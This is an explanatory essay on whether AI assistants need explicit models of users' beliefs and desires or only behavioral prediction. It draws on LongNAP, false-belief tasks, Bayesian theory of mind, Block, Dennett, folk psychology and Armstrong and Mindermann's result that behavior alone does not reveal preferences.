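# Whether AI needs explicit models of human minds or only accurate behavioral prediction

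## What it means to predict people with or without a model of their minds

Artificial intelligence systems that work with people have to anticipate what they will do. A video site ranks clips by how likely someone is to watch them, a self-driving car has to allow for what the next driver will do, and an assistant is more useful if it opens the right file before its user asks. Engineers can build a system that predicts behavior from regularities in past behavior alone, or one that represents what a person believes and wants and uses that to predict what the person will do. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, and to use them to predict, explain or influence behavior, *theory of mind*. It is an open question whether AI needs something like this to serve human goals, or whether accurate prediction of behavior is enough.

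Two research teams with several members in common have built assistants that record what happens on a person's screen and do small jobs before anyone asks for them, but their approaches are quite different. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) presents LongNAP, a model trained to predict what a phone user will do next. The researchers collected a month of screenshots from 20 people's phones, covering 1,800 hours of use, and had another AI model label about 360,000 actions. They then trained a separate copy of LongNAP for each person. Given the last 16 actions, it predicts the next eight. Nobody has to report what the user was thinking, because a language model can compare the prediction with what the user then does and score the match between 0 and 1. On data from a later week, LongNAP averaged 0.38, against 0.27 for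 the best alternative, and 17% of its predictions scored at least 0.5, which the researchers count as mostly correct. A demonstration program called SleepWalk passes the predictions to an agent that carries them out on a computer.

A year earlier, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) used a different approach. Its system turns screenshots into sentences about the user's behavior, knowledge, beliefs and preferences, each with a confidence score. Given a wedding invitation on the screen, it writes that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with confidence 1.0, and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with confidence 0.4. An assistant that uses these sentences found Shaikh a place to rent a suit within budget. When 18 people checked what the system had written about them from their email, they rated the sentences about 76% accurate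 overall, and those with the highest confidence 100% accurate.

LongNAP is designed as a *behavior predictor*. It maps a situation to what a person will probably do, and its designers gave it no variables for beliefs or desires. In a system with an *explicit model*, the designers build in those variables and a rule for how beliefs and desires together produce actions. An *implicit model* also represents beliefs and desires, but it arises in training because it helps with prediction. It counts as a model only if researchers can decode it from the system's internals and show that it affects the output.

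Real systems mix these categories. LongNAP writes a few lines of reasoning before each prediction, and some of them read like character sketches ("Procrastinates heavily on paper writing and figures"). Removing the reasoning lowered the average score for five users from 0.38 to 0.30, so it helps prediction, though Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether it is accurate or faithful. The sentences in the 2025 system are explicitly about beliefs and preferences, but they are free-form text mixed with notes on what the user is doing at the moment, and no fixed rule turns them into actions. *AutoToM* (2025) is a clearer example of an explicit model. It sets up variables for a person's beliefs and goals and calculates how probable each is, given what the person does.

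These systems are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) gives the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague, perhaps because they thought about what the colleague wants, or perhaps because they always open doors. The colleague sees the same thing either way. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, go further, arguing that researchers who credit AI with theory of mind are really talking about behavioral prediction, not genuine mental states. That may be right about the machine's own mental states, but an assistant can represent its user's beliefs without having any beliefs itself, and the question here is only whether it represents them.

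### Predicting a person and serving a person

An assistant may have to both predict its user and serve them, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) illustrates this with Harold, who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north parking lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict from experience that he will go north. She also knows that he leaves by the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot, so his using that door reliably predicts where he will eat. But if she wants to help him find the truck, urging him out of the south door won't work, because he still believes the truck is in the north lot and will walk around the building to get there. Telling him to look out of the south window will work, because seeing the truck changes his belief.

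A forecast can rest on any reliable correlation, but a plan to change what someone does has to identify causes. This argument applies better to new interventions than to familiar ones. Ho and colleagues point out that Grace may also fall into the habit of using a phrase that makes Harold smile, without a model of Harold or a forecast of his reaction. Much everyday helpfulness may work the same way.

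An AI system serves a person well when it does what they would want after time to think and with the relevant facts in view. This can differ from what the person does and from what they approve of at the moment. Shaikh and colleagues raise this problem with their own system, noting that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. If LongNAP were perfectly accurate, SleepWalk could correctly predict that such a user was about to watch videos and open the app every evening at nine. The user might even tap "yes" if asked, but the next morning would still rather have finished their paper.

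What people want on reflection is a difficult standard to apply because nobody can observe it directly. Regrets, stated plans and second thoughts are evidence of it, but they can conflict. The standard is no easier to meet for a system with a mental-state model. An assistant may correctly infer that a user wants to watch another video, but that desire isn't necessarily the one that should guide the assistant.

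### The Sally and Anne task

Psychologists studying children long ago faced the problem of distinguishing the ability to predict behavior from the ability to understand minds. Their standard tool is the *false-belief task*, which tests whether someone can predict what a person will do when that person hasn't seen the facts change. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used the best-known version, which involves two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Two control questions check that the child knows where the marble really is and remembers where it was at the start. In a second round, the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket, to identify children who merely favor one location.

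All 61 children answered the control questions correctly. Of 27 preschoolers without a diagnosis, 23 pointed to the basket both times, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did; the other 16 pointed to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that the children who passed had predicted the doll's behavior from the doll's belief.

The results show that those children could keep what they knew apart from what Sally would do, but not how they did it. They could have used the rule "people look for a thing where they last saw it". Sally last saw the marble in the basket, so under this rule she will look there in both rounds. The rule mentions people, things, places and seeing, but nothing in it stands for a belief. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point about Sally in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory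 of Mind*, and Ho, Saxe and Cushman make it about Harold and his truck. The same problem arises in research on infants. The experiment in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* could not rule out that babies apply the rule to whoever is searching.

*The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes a task to which the last-seen rule doesn't apply. A child learns that an M&M box contains a key, then has to say what someone who has never looked inside would think is in it. Another simple rule, that people expect a package to contain what its label says, gives the right answer, and it isn't much of a theory of mind either. Each new task may require another such rule, whereas the concept of belief covers them all. That gives us reason to expect predictors that use these rules and predictors that model beliefs to give different answers in unfamiliar cases, and to distrust any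 single test as evidence for a mental-state model.

### Working back from actions to beliefs and desires

An explicit model starts from a forward story: what a person believes and what they want together lead to an action. Someone who wants a book and thinks the library is open walks to the library. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote such a story down as a probability model and ran it backward, from the action to the state of mind. In its simplest form the calculation is Bayes' rule:

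P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The left side is the probability that a person has a particular belief and desire, given the action the observer has seen. It is proportional to the probability that someone with that belief and desire would take that action, times the probability of that combination before the observer saw the action.

Suppose a woman walks into a kitchen. An open box with an apple in it is near the door, and a covered basket is at the far end. She walks past the box to the basket. She may want an apple or an orange, and she may believe that the basket holds an orange or that it is empty. Before she moves, all four combinations of desire and belief are equally likely. The numbers in the fourth column are assumptions about how people act.

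| She wants | She believes the basket holds | Probability before | Chance that she walks to the basket | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an orange | an orange | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| an orange | nothing | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| an apple | an orange | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| an apple | nothing | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Multiplying the third column by the fourth gives 0.225, 0.05, 0.0125 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each by 0.30 gives the last column. The probability that she wants an orange is therefore 0.92, and the probability that she believes there is one in the basket is 0.79. The inference holds even if the basket is empty, because it is about her belief.

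Different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same walk. If the observer had heard someone tell her that the basket was empty, and so gave her only a 10% chance of believing otherwise, the most likely explanation, with probability 0.56, would be that she wants an orange, thinks the basket is empty, and is checking anyway. Baker and colleagues give a similar example of a student who turns up at a locked library. He may think it is open, or he may need a book so badly that even a slim chance is worth the walk. If he arrives after hours with a book due tomorrow, he may only want the drop box.

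*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment that compared this method with a shortcut. Sixteen people watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one animation, the student passes the Korean truck, looks around the corner, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck around the corner, although none appears in the scene. The full model produced the same result. Over 73 scenarios, its estimates correlated with the viewers' judgments at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The shortcut used a set of weights to link the student's movements directly to the ratings. Its correlation was 0.77 for beliefs, nearly the same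 as the full model's, but only 0.62 for desires.

This is decent evidence that people reason about one another in something like this way, and that wants are harder than beliefs to infer from movement. It is weaker evidence that the method finds out what real people want. The study tested the method against viewers' judgments about a cartoon student, who has no real wants to check the answers against. The analysis also left out five further scenarios in which the student's route made no sense for a rational agent, although real users often act irrationally.

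In engineering terms, a *policy* is a rule that gives the action taken in each situation, such as "go to the basket if it might hold an orange, otherwise take the apple". A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation and action according to how much the agent wants it, with more for an orange than an apple and a small deduction for every step. The *planner* is whatever process, rational or not, turns the reward function into the policy. In the 2011 model, the planner is nearly rational. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the reward the agent can expect from that action and β sets how consistently the agent picks the best one. If the basket is worth two units more than the box and β is 1, the woman goes to the basket about 88% of the time. If β is 0, she goes to it half the time.

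A behavior predictor learns the policy directly. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function behind observed behavior, which requires assuming something about the planner. In the kitchen example, the fourth column contains that assumption. If the woman walks to the far end of every kitchen out of habit, all four entries should be equal, and an observer can learn nothing from her walk about which fruit she prefers. An observer who kept the original numbers would still conclude that she loves oranges. This mismatch between what a model assumes about people and how people are is called *misspecification*, and it is the constant risk of using explicit models.

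### Wants, new situations and correction

Whether a behavior predictor can serve people well depends on three questions. The most basic is whether prediction alone reveals what people want. A flawless forecast of the procrastinator's evenings would include the videos they watch but not their regret, unless the regret also shows in their behavior. More behavioral data alone would not solve this problem. Even complete knowledge of a person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, provably does not determine their reward function, meaning what they want, without assumptions about how they choose actions to pursue their goals.

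Another question is whether prediction holds up when people use a system in situations that differ from those it was trained on, which engineers call *distribution shift*. Ho, Saxe and Cushman observe that Grace may know from experience how Harold will react to an empty parking lot, but not how he will react if he finds a gorilla there, or his grandmother. A causal model of his mind at least gives her somewhere to start. For LongNAP, an unfamiliar user is already a mild shift. Its lead over the best alternative was 39% when it had trained on the person in question and 13% when it had trained only on others. The remaining lead shows that it had learned something that carries over from one person to the next, but experiments will have to determine how far such learning extends. Some of these experiments look for representations of belief inside language models.

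The remaining question is *corrigibility*, a system's readiness to be corrected, changed or shut down by the people responsible for it. Suppose the user cancels what SleepWalk is doing. With enough examples, a behavior predictor will forecast such cancellations very well. Whether the assistant then stops depends on what its designers built besides the predictor. They may have given it a rule to stop when told, or an estimate of what the user wants, which the cancellation should revise.

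## Perfect prediction in philosophy of mind: Block's lookup table and Dennett's Martians

Real predictors such as LongNAP make mistakes, and it is hard to tell whether a mental-state model or more data would fix them. Philosophers avoid this difficulty by imagining predictors that are never wrong. Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply to everything anyone could say to it, and Daniel Dennett wrote about Martians who forecast human behavior from physics alone. Neither the machine nor the Martians need the concepts of belief and desire to do this, so accuracy alone does not provide whatever they lack.

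### A stored reply to every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it can reply sensibly to anything a person might type. Block described a machine that could do this but that he thought had no intelligence.

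The machine works from a list of conversations. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. Suppose a very large team of programmers writes down every one in which one party responds sensibly. They write that party's responses as Block's Aunt Bertha would, to give it a definite personality. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

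The list would be absurdly long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a conversation of only 100 words could be any of (10^4)^100 = 10^400 strings. Most are gibberish, but if one in 10^100 made sense, that would still leave 10^300, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block estimates the number for an hour-long conversation, which he takes to be about 100 sentences of 20 words each. He guesses that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of that length, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings. A branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might type would be much smaller, because only the judge's 50 sentences would multiply the possibilities, but it would still have about 10^750 branches.

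Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. In his view, it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems like a genius until we learn his method. The machine is stupid because it does so little with what the judge tells it, and it would be just as stupid if its list had come about by accident. Being built by people doesn't rule out intelligence, since engineers could build a machine that learns and solves problems by general principles, and its intelligence would be its own.

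Block also lets the programmers use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The resulting list perfectly predicts her side of any hour-long typed conversation, and nothing in it stands for a belief or a desire, but the programmers needed a model of her to write it. The example shows that a predictor can run without a model of mental states, but leaves open whether anyone could build such a predictor without using one. Recordings of what people do would not let an AI company avoid this problem, because they cover only what has already happened.

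Block discusses this limitation in reply to the objection that a list from last year has no good answer to a question about this week's news. He suggests that the programmers imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years, or that they keep updating the list. This is a fair reply if the question is whether the machine is intelligent, since intelligent people can be ignorant of the news. But such ignorance is a serious weakness in a predictor that people rely on. The machine cannot use its existing entries to work out a missing one, so any distribution shift that the programmers failed to foresee leaves it without an answer.

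### The Martians and the stockbroker

Calculating behavior from physics avoids this weakness. Block briefly describes a machine that tracks every particle in your body and computes how your fingers will move on the keyboard. The machine wouldn't have to grow with the length of the conversation, because it would keep solving the same equations. It could also handle this week's news, since your body obeys the same laws whatever has happened.

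The Martians in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) can predict the behavior of the whole human race from physics. Dennett had argued that we can predict many things by taking the *intentional stance*. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and expect it to pursue its goals in light of its beliefs. We can also predict a thing from its physical makeup, or from its design, as we do when we trust an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Robert Nozick objected that the intentional stance might only be a convenience. An engineer can predict a thermostat without thinking of it as wanting the room warmer. Martians who knew enough physics could predict us without thinking of us as wanting anything, and then it seems that we count as believers only for observers as limited as ourselves.

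Dennett answers with a stockbroker who decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he places the order. According to Dennett, they miss that these details hardly matter. The broker could have dialed with his other hand or worded the order differently, or a colleague could have made the call, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Physically these events have little in common, but they are all orders for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians could rerun their calculation for each variation, but without the idea of an order, the identical results would look to them like a long run of coincidences.

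In another example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen. Her side of the call makes clear that someone she calls "dear" will be home within the hour with the boss, and that she wants him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will pull up within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to follow the car through every intersection, including one five miles away where the driver slows down just enough to avoid a collision. The human knows none of this, so the human's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

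Dennett bases his case that the pattern is objective on successes like this one. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is a fact about the world. It helps us predict what Mrs. Gardner's caller will do, but if we say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, we predict nothing we didn't already know.

Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* has a more exact criterion. A pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if no one has thought of that description. For example, listing a grid of 900 black and white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes with nine strays, we can describe the stripes briefly and then give the position of each stray in 10 bits, which adds only 90 bits. If the dots are random, no shorter description exists.

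Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. Each cell follows a single rule about how many of its neighbors are on, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer who knows this can predict the grid by working out white's best move, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This prediction is more likely to be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck it, but it takes vastly less computation. Dennett thinks we avoid about as much computation whenever we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him.

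This is a good argument that talk of beliefs and desires picks out something real. It is less clear that the Martians are worse off for missing it, since their predictions are always right and beings with unlimited computing power don't need short descriptions. They would have more trouble if they wanted to help the stockbroker. They could calculate the results of anything they did for him, including what he would say about it afterward, but nothing in the calculation would identify which result he wants.

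### Whether it matters what happens inside

Dennett's view also makes it harder to separate behavior predictors from mental-state models. He holds that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts. He is describing the people and machines we predict, but the same applies to a machine that does the predicting. Suppose a program forecasts where people will look for things, and its forecasts change in the right way whenever someone has missed an event, misread a label or heard a lie, even in situations unlike any in its training data. We could most easily anticipate its forecasts by assuming that it keeps track of what each person believes. On Dennett's view, that may be enough to say that it attributes beliefs, even though its designers gave it no variable for them. The standard for an implicit model is stricter because it also requires evidence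 from inside the program.

The Martians are a difficult case for the more lenient standard. Their forecasts also change whenever someone has heard a lie, because hearing a lie changes the brain, but Dennett insists that they have missed the pattern. So he too seems to think that attributing beliefs requires more than predicting correctly.

Realists about belief say that a system needs the right internal structure to have beliefs. Block's list is a strong example for them, because its replies are as good as a person's but nothing inside it looks like thinking. Jerry Fodor went further, holding that beliefs are real only if they are structures in the brain, written in something like an inner language. Everyday talk of beliefs would then work because it roughly picks out these structures. Dennett answers that an orderly pattern can come from a disorderly process. A bird's wing conforms to the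 principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and a person may reason in a regular way without a separate item in the brain for each belief.

Dennett still cares about what goes on inside. A thermostat needs hardly any machinery to "believe" that a room is cold, but it needs much more if we give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. The number of possible situations soon becomes too large for a finite brain to store a response to each. Dennett infers that the brain must have a compact way of representing things that extends to new cases, perhaps one that resembles language, though he thinks this is far from certain.

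Block reports that Dennett would amend the definition of intelligence for the same reason, requiring that a system reply sensibly without running into this explosion, and the list would then fail. Block responds, it seems correctly, that this concedes his point, because the new condition is about how a system arrives at its replies.

They still disagree about whether there is always a fact about what someone believes, which could matter a good deal to an assistant. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, whose detailed accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants both predict her behavior well over the long run. But Brown's account implies that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs. Even her death wouldn't necessarily settle it, because Jones could attribute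 the failed prediction to the errors that any such account makes. Anyone designing a system to look after Ella has reason to keep looking for further evidence, as a realist would, because a system that predicts her well on average could still be wrong about whether she will kill herself.

### Doing without the theory of belief and desire

Philosophers call our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires *folk psychology*. On the standard view, called the *theory-theory*, people who do this are applying a theory, mostly without noticing. The theory has rough laws. One is that someone who wants a thing and believes they can get it by some action will take that action, unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another way of getting it.

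Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, agrees that folk psychology is a theory but argues that it may well be radically false. He says it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, or how a baby learns before it can speak. It has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and we are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining people with it. Churchland worries most that its categories don't connect with those of neuroscience. He compares it to alchemy, which explained the properties of metals by spirits within them. An ingenious alchemist could have defended the spirit of mercury by redefining it as whatever makes a substance shine and melt. Churchland thinks that philosophers who define beliefs by their causes and effects are protecting a bad theory in the same way. If he is right, an engineer who builds an explicit model of beliefs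 and desires starts with a misspecified one.

His conclusion is more cautious than the comparison suggests, since he says only that we should take the elimination of folk psychology seriously as a possibility. He also grants that people predict one another with it remarkably well, and Dennett builds his reply on that success. Einstein's mechanics is more accurate than Newton's, but engineers still use Newton's because it is easier and its errors rarely matter. A neuroscience that predicted people better but needed vastly more data and computation would be a poor replacement for folk psychology for most purposes. Folk psychology's failure to explain sleep also doesn't clearly show that it is wrong about why someone walked to the library.

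The poor fit with neuroscience is a more serious problem, but it doesn't favor behavior predictors. Churchland expects a better theory of what goes on inside people, and an AI system that used it would still have a model of the mind, with different variables. Until then, people will keep using the old vocabulary to tell their assistants what they want.

Other philosophers doubt that we use a theory at all. Robert Gordon, in *Folk Psychology as Simulation* (1986), proposed that we predict others by *simulation*, using our own minds as stand-ins for theirs. Jane Heal independently made a similar proposal the same year, and Alvin Goldman later developed another version. *Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols 1992) rejects the view but explains it with an analogy. An engineer can predict how a new plane will fly by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by testing a model in a wind tunnel. On this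 view, when we predict a person, we already have a working model in ourselves. We feed pretend beliefs and desires into our own decision-making system, disconnect it from the systems that move the body, and see what it decides. If simulation theory is right, Churchland's argument fails, because it assumes that we use a theory.

Gordon argues in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* that simulation spares the brain from storing a theory of systems like itself and requires very few thoughts about beliefs. When we see a puddle in someone's path, we expect them to step around it because it is there, without considering whether they believe it is. We have to drop the puddle from the facts that guide the simulation only if they are staring at a phone, and then we expect them to step in it. Gordon says we likewise predict what Sally will do in the false-belief task by leaving out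 whatever happened while she was away. Like Baker and colleagues, he thinks we understand an action by working back to the goals behind it. But he thinks we do this by running our own planning process in reverse, and he points out that Baker and colleagues granted that simulation would fit their data equally well.

As Stich and Nichols explain, the method works only if the predictor's decision-making system is similar to the other person's and the pretend beliefs and desires are close to the real ones. That is often a safe assumption between friends. Gordon admits that it is less safe between people from distant cultures, and it is a very large assumption for an AI system. Simulation also has difficulty explaining behavior, because different motives can lead to the same action. If a stranger in a restaurant addresses us in a foreign language, he may want to ask us something, to impress us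 or to make us laugh, and a simulation of any of these could end with him speaking that language. Goldman advises preferring the explanation that seems natural to us, which a machine could do only if the same things seemed natural to it.

Simulation also doesn't fully avoid mental-state models. It needs no theory connecting beliefs and desires to actions, but it must still start from the right beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Goldman's version even requires that we be able to ascribe mental states to ourselves before we can ascribe them to others. Gordon rejects that requirement. But a machine that drops the puddle from its simulation of one pedestrian and keeps it for another is tracking what each of them knows, whatever we call the adjustment.

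So prediction without any representation of mental states is possible in principle. The open questions are how much storage or information it requires and how well it extends to new cases. Block's list needs more entries than there are atoms and has no response for a situation it doesn't include. The Martians can predict what happens in any situation, but only if they know the state of every particle involved. Neither method is practical for a neural network trained on human behavior. It can't store a response to every situation, so it has to learn regularities that carry over to new ones. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) suggests that humans learn their own models of the world in a similar way, by extracting Dennett's real patterns from what they perceive. Beliefs and desires are an unusually compact pattern, so a network might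 learn them too. It might also learn something simpler, such as the last-seen rule, which usually works but fails when someone tells Sally that her marble has moved.

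## A proof that knowing all of a person's behavior does not reveal what they want

Dennett's Martians could calculate everything the stockbroker would do without identifying which outcome he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result about any observer. Even an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation can't work out what the person wants without assuming something about how people choose. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but the paper argues that this doesn't solve the problem either.

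### When the observer knows how people choose

Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how a person turns wants into actions. Economists and computer scientists have studied this case for decades, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the results. Take a woman who walks to the station every morning and boards a train to the city. She probably wants to get to work, but another reward function fits her behavior just as well:

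R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s, so the reward is highest for whatever she usually does. If she chooses by the exponential rule that Baker and colleagues used, with β set to 1, this reward function produces exactly the behavior the observer has seen. The two explanations predict different behavior when the trains stop running. She will look for a bus if she wants to get to work, but she will walk to the station anyway if she only wants to do what she usually does.

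Any assignment of numbers to situations produces such an alternative. It adds a situation's number to the person's reward when she enters that situation and subtracts it when she leaves, with an adjustment for how much she discounts the future. These changes cancel out over time, so they never affect which plan is best, and nobody could detect them by watching her. But they cancel only as long as her actions have their usual consequences, so the alternatives can give different predictions if those consequences change.

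An observer can often resolve this ambiguity by watching the same person in more than one setting. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two settings are enough to recover the reward function, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that when agents care about one another, an observer has to see them in several groups to find out what they want for themselves, even if the observer knows how altruistic each of them is.

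With a reasonable assumption about how people choose, inverse reinforcement learning can work well in practice. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes based on the inferred preferences were 16 to 24% better by the researchers' measure. Researchers can also use the method to infer what people believe by assuming what they want. Economists assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, which let them infer what servers believe about their chances with each kind of serve.

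### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption about how people choose. Their observer knows a person's policy π completely, and also knows how actions change the world, so watching the person any longer would add nothing. They describe the person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function, with every reward between −1 and 1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy:

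p(R) = π

The observer has to recover both the planner p and the reward function R from the policy π, which is like finding two numbers from their sum. The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, take any R and let p be the planner that returns π whatever the rewards. Then p(R) = π. So even complete knowledge of someone's behavior doesn't rule out any reward function.

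That planner is an absurd account of a human being, but calling it absurd is already a judgment about how people choose. An observer who uses Bayes' rule has the same problem, because calculating how likely the behavior is under a given reward function requires a probability for each possible planner, and the behavior doesn't provide one. The paper treats this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

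Designers might hope that a cautious assistant could at least avoid doing much harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that there is no such guarantee. The *regret* of a plan is the reward that the best plan would have earned minus the reward that this plan earns. For any plan π′ that the assistant follows,

max over R of Regret(π′, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret possible for any plan and any R)

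A person's behavior fits both a reward function and its reverse, in which every sign is flipped, so an assistant that knows only the behavior cannot tell which one describes what the person wants. Suppose the best plan earns 10 under the original function and the worst earns 0. Under the reverse, the worst plan becomes the best. A plan that earns 7 under the original is 3 short of the best, but it is 7 short under the reverse. The two shortfalls add up to 10 for any plan, so whichever plan the assistant picks is at least 5 short of the best under one of the two functions. This bound describes the worst case, and a typical assistant could do much better.

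### Four explanations of one habit

Suppose Leo eats potato chips whenever an open bag is within reach but never buys them at the supermarket. If someone asks whether he would like to eat fewer chips, he says yes. The first three rows of the table apply to Leo the paper's three *degenerate* explanations, meaning ones that fit the behavior trivially. The last row is closer to what a friend might say about him. The numbers are the rewards for each pair of options.

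| Explanation | How Leo chooses | Eat / leave the chips | Buy / don't buy | Say yes / no | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | follows fixed habits, whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | nothing, because he wants nothing |
| Greedy planner | picks the highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | letting him do exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy planner | picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | getting him to do the opposite |
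| Weak will | picks the highest reward unless food is within reach | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | keeping chips out of his reach |

All four explanations predict that Leo will eat the chips in front of him, leave the ones in the supermarket and say yes to the question. But they imply different kinds of help. An assistant that accepted the greedy explanation would pass him the bag. One that accepted the anti-greedy explanation would take the bag away, but would also fill his shopping cart with chips. His answer to the question doesn't show which explanation is right, because giving it is one more action that all four explain.

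Some real systems act as if the greedy explanation were true. Examples are SleepWalk, which carries out LongNAP's predictions, and a video feed that ranks clips only by how likely someone is to click on them.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate ones, even though most people would dismiss them as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any explanation that fits Leo also yields his policy, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. One more short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate explanation. For the greedy one, the instruction is to give a reward of 1 to the action in the policy and 0 to every other action, then pick the action with the highest reward. All three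 degenerate explanations are therefore within a few instructions of the simplest explanation possible.

Reversing the true explanation also makes it only slightly longer. If Leo wants to eat fewer chips but is weak-willed, we can say instead that he wants to eat more and that his planner gets everything backward. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation gives the same behavior and adds only about two minus signs to the description.

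These results depend on a programming language that can express such instructions briefly, as ordinary languages can. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation had the shortest code, but they would have to know it first. Penalizing slow programs doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't either, because a contrived explanation could use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

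### Whether the true explanation could be the simplest

The paper proves that degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as possible, but only conjectures that the true explanation is more complex. It argues that an account of what someone wants needs a great deal of detail about their mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state how far each such choice falls short of what the person wants. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and one person's answers may change with the order of the questions. If the policy contained the answer in a simple form, we might expect philosophers or economists to have found it by now.

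The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replies that simplicity may be enough to identify the true explanation. Suppose the shortest program that produces Leo's behavior works by running his real wants through his real way of choosing. The degenerate explanations contain his policy, so they would have to include that program plus a few extra instructions, and the true explanation would be the simplest. The evidence about human biases shows that the true explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behavior it produces. Kokotajlo adds that the argument against simplicity would also undermine physics. We could describe the universe as a void with a single law that whatever has happened must happen, yet we don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

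This is a good objection to the conjecture. The comparison with physics is weaker, because physicists mainly need their theories to predict what happens, including in experiments that nobody has run. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge would change no predictions and leave no one worse off. Reversing Leo's wants and his planner together also changes no predictions, but an assistant that was helping him would now harm him. A strict preference for simplicity might still favor the version without the extra minus signs, but only by a very small margin, which is little to rely on when a mistake would harm Leo.

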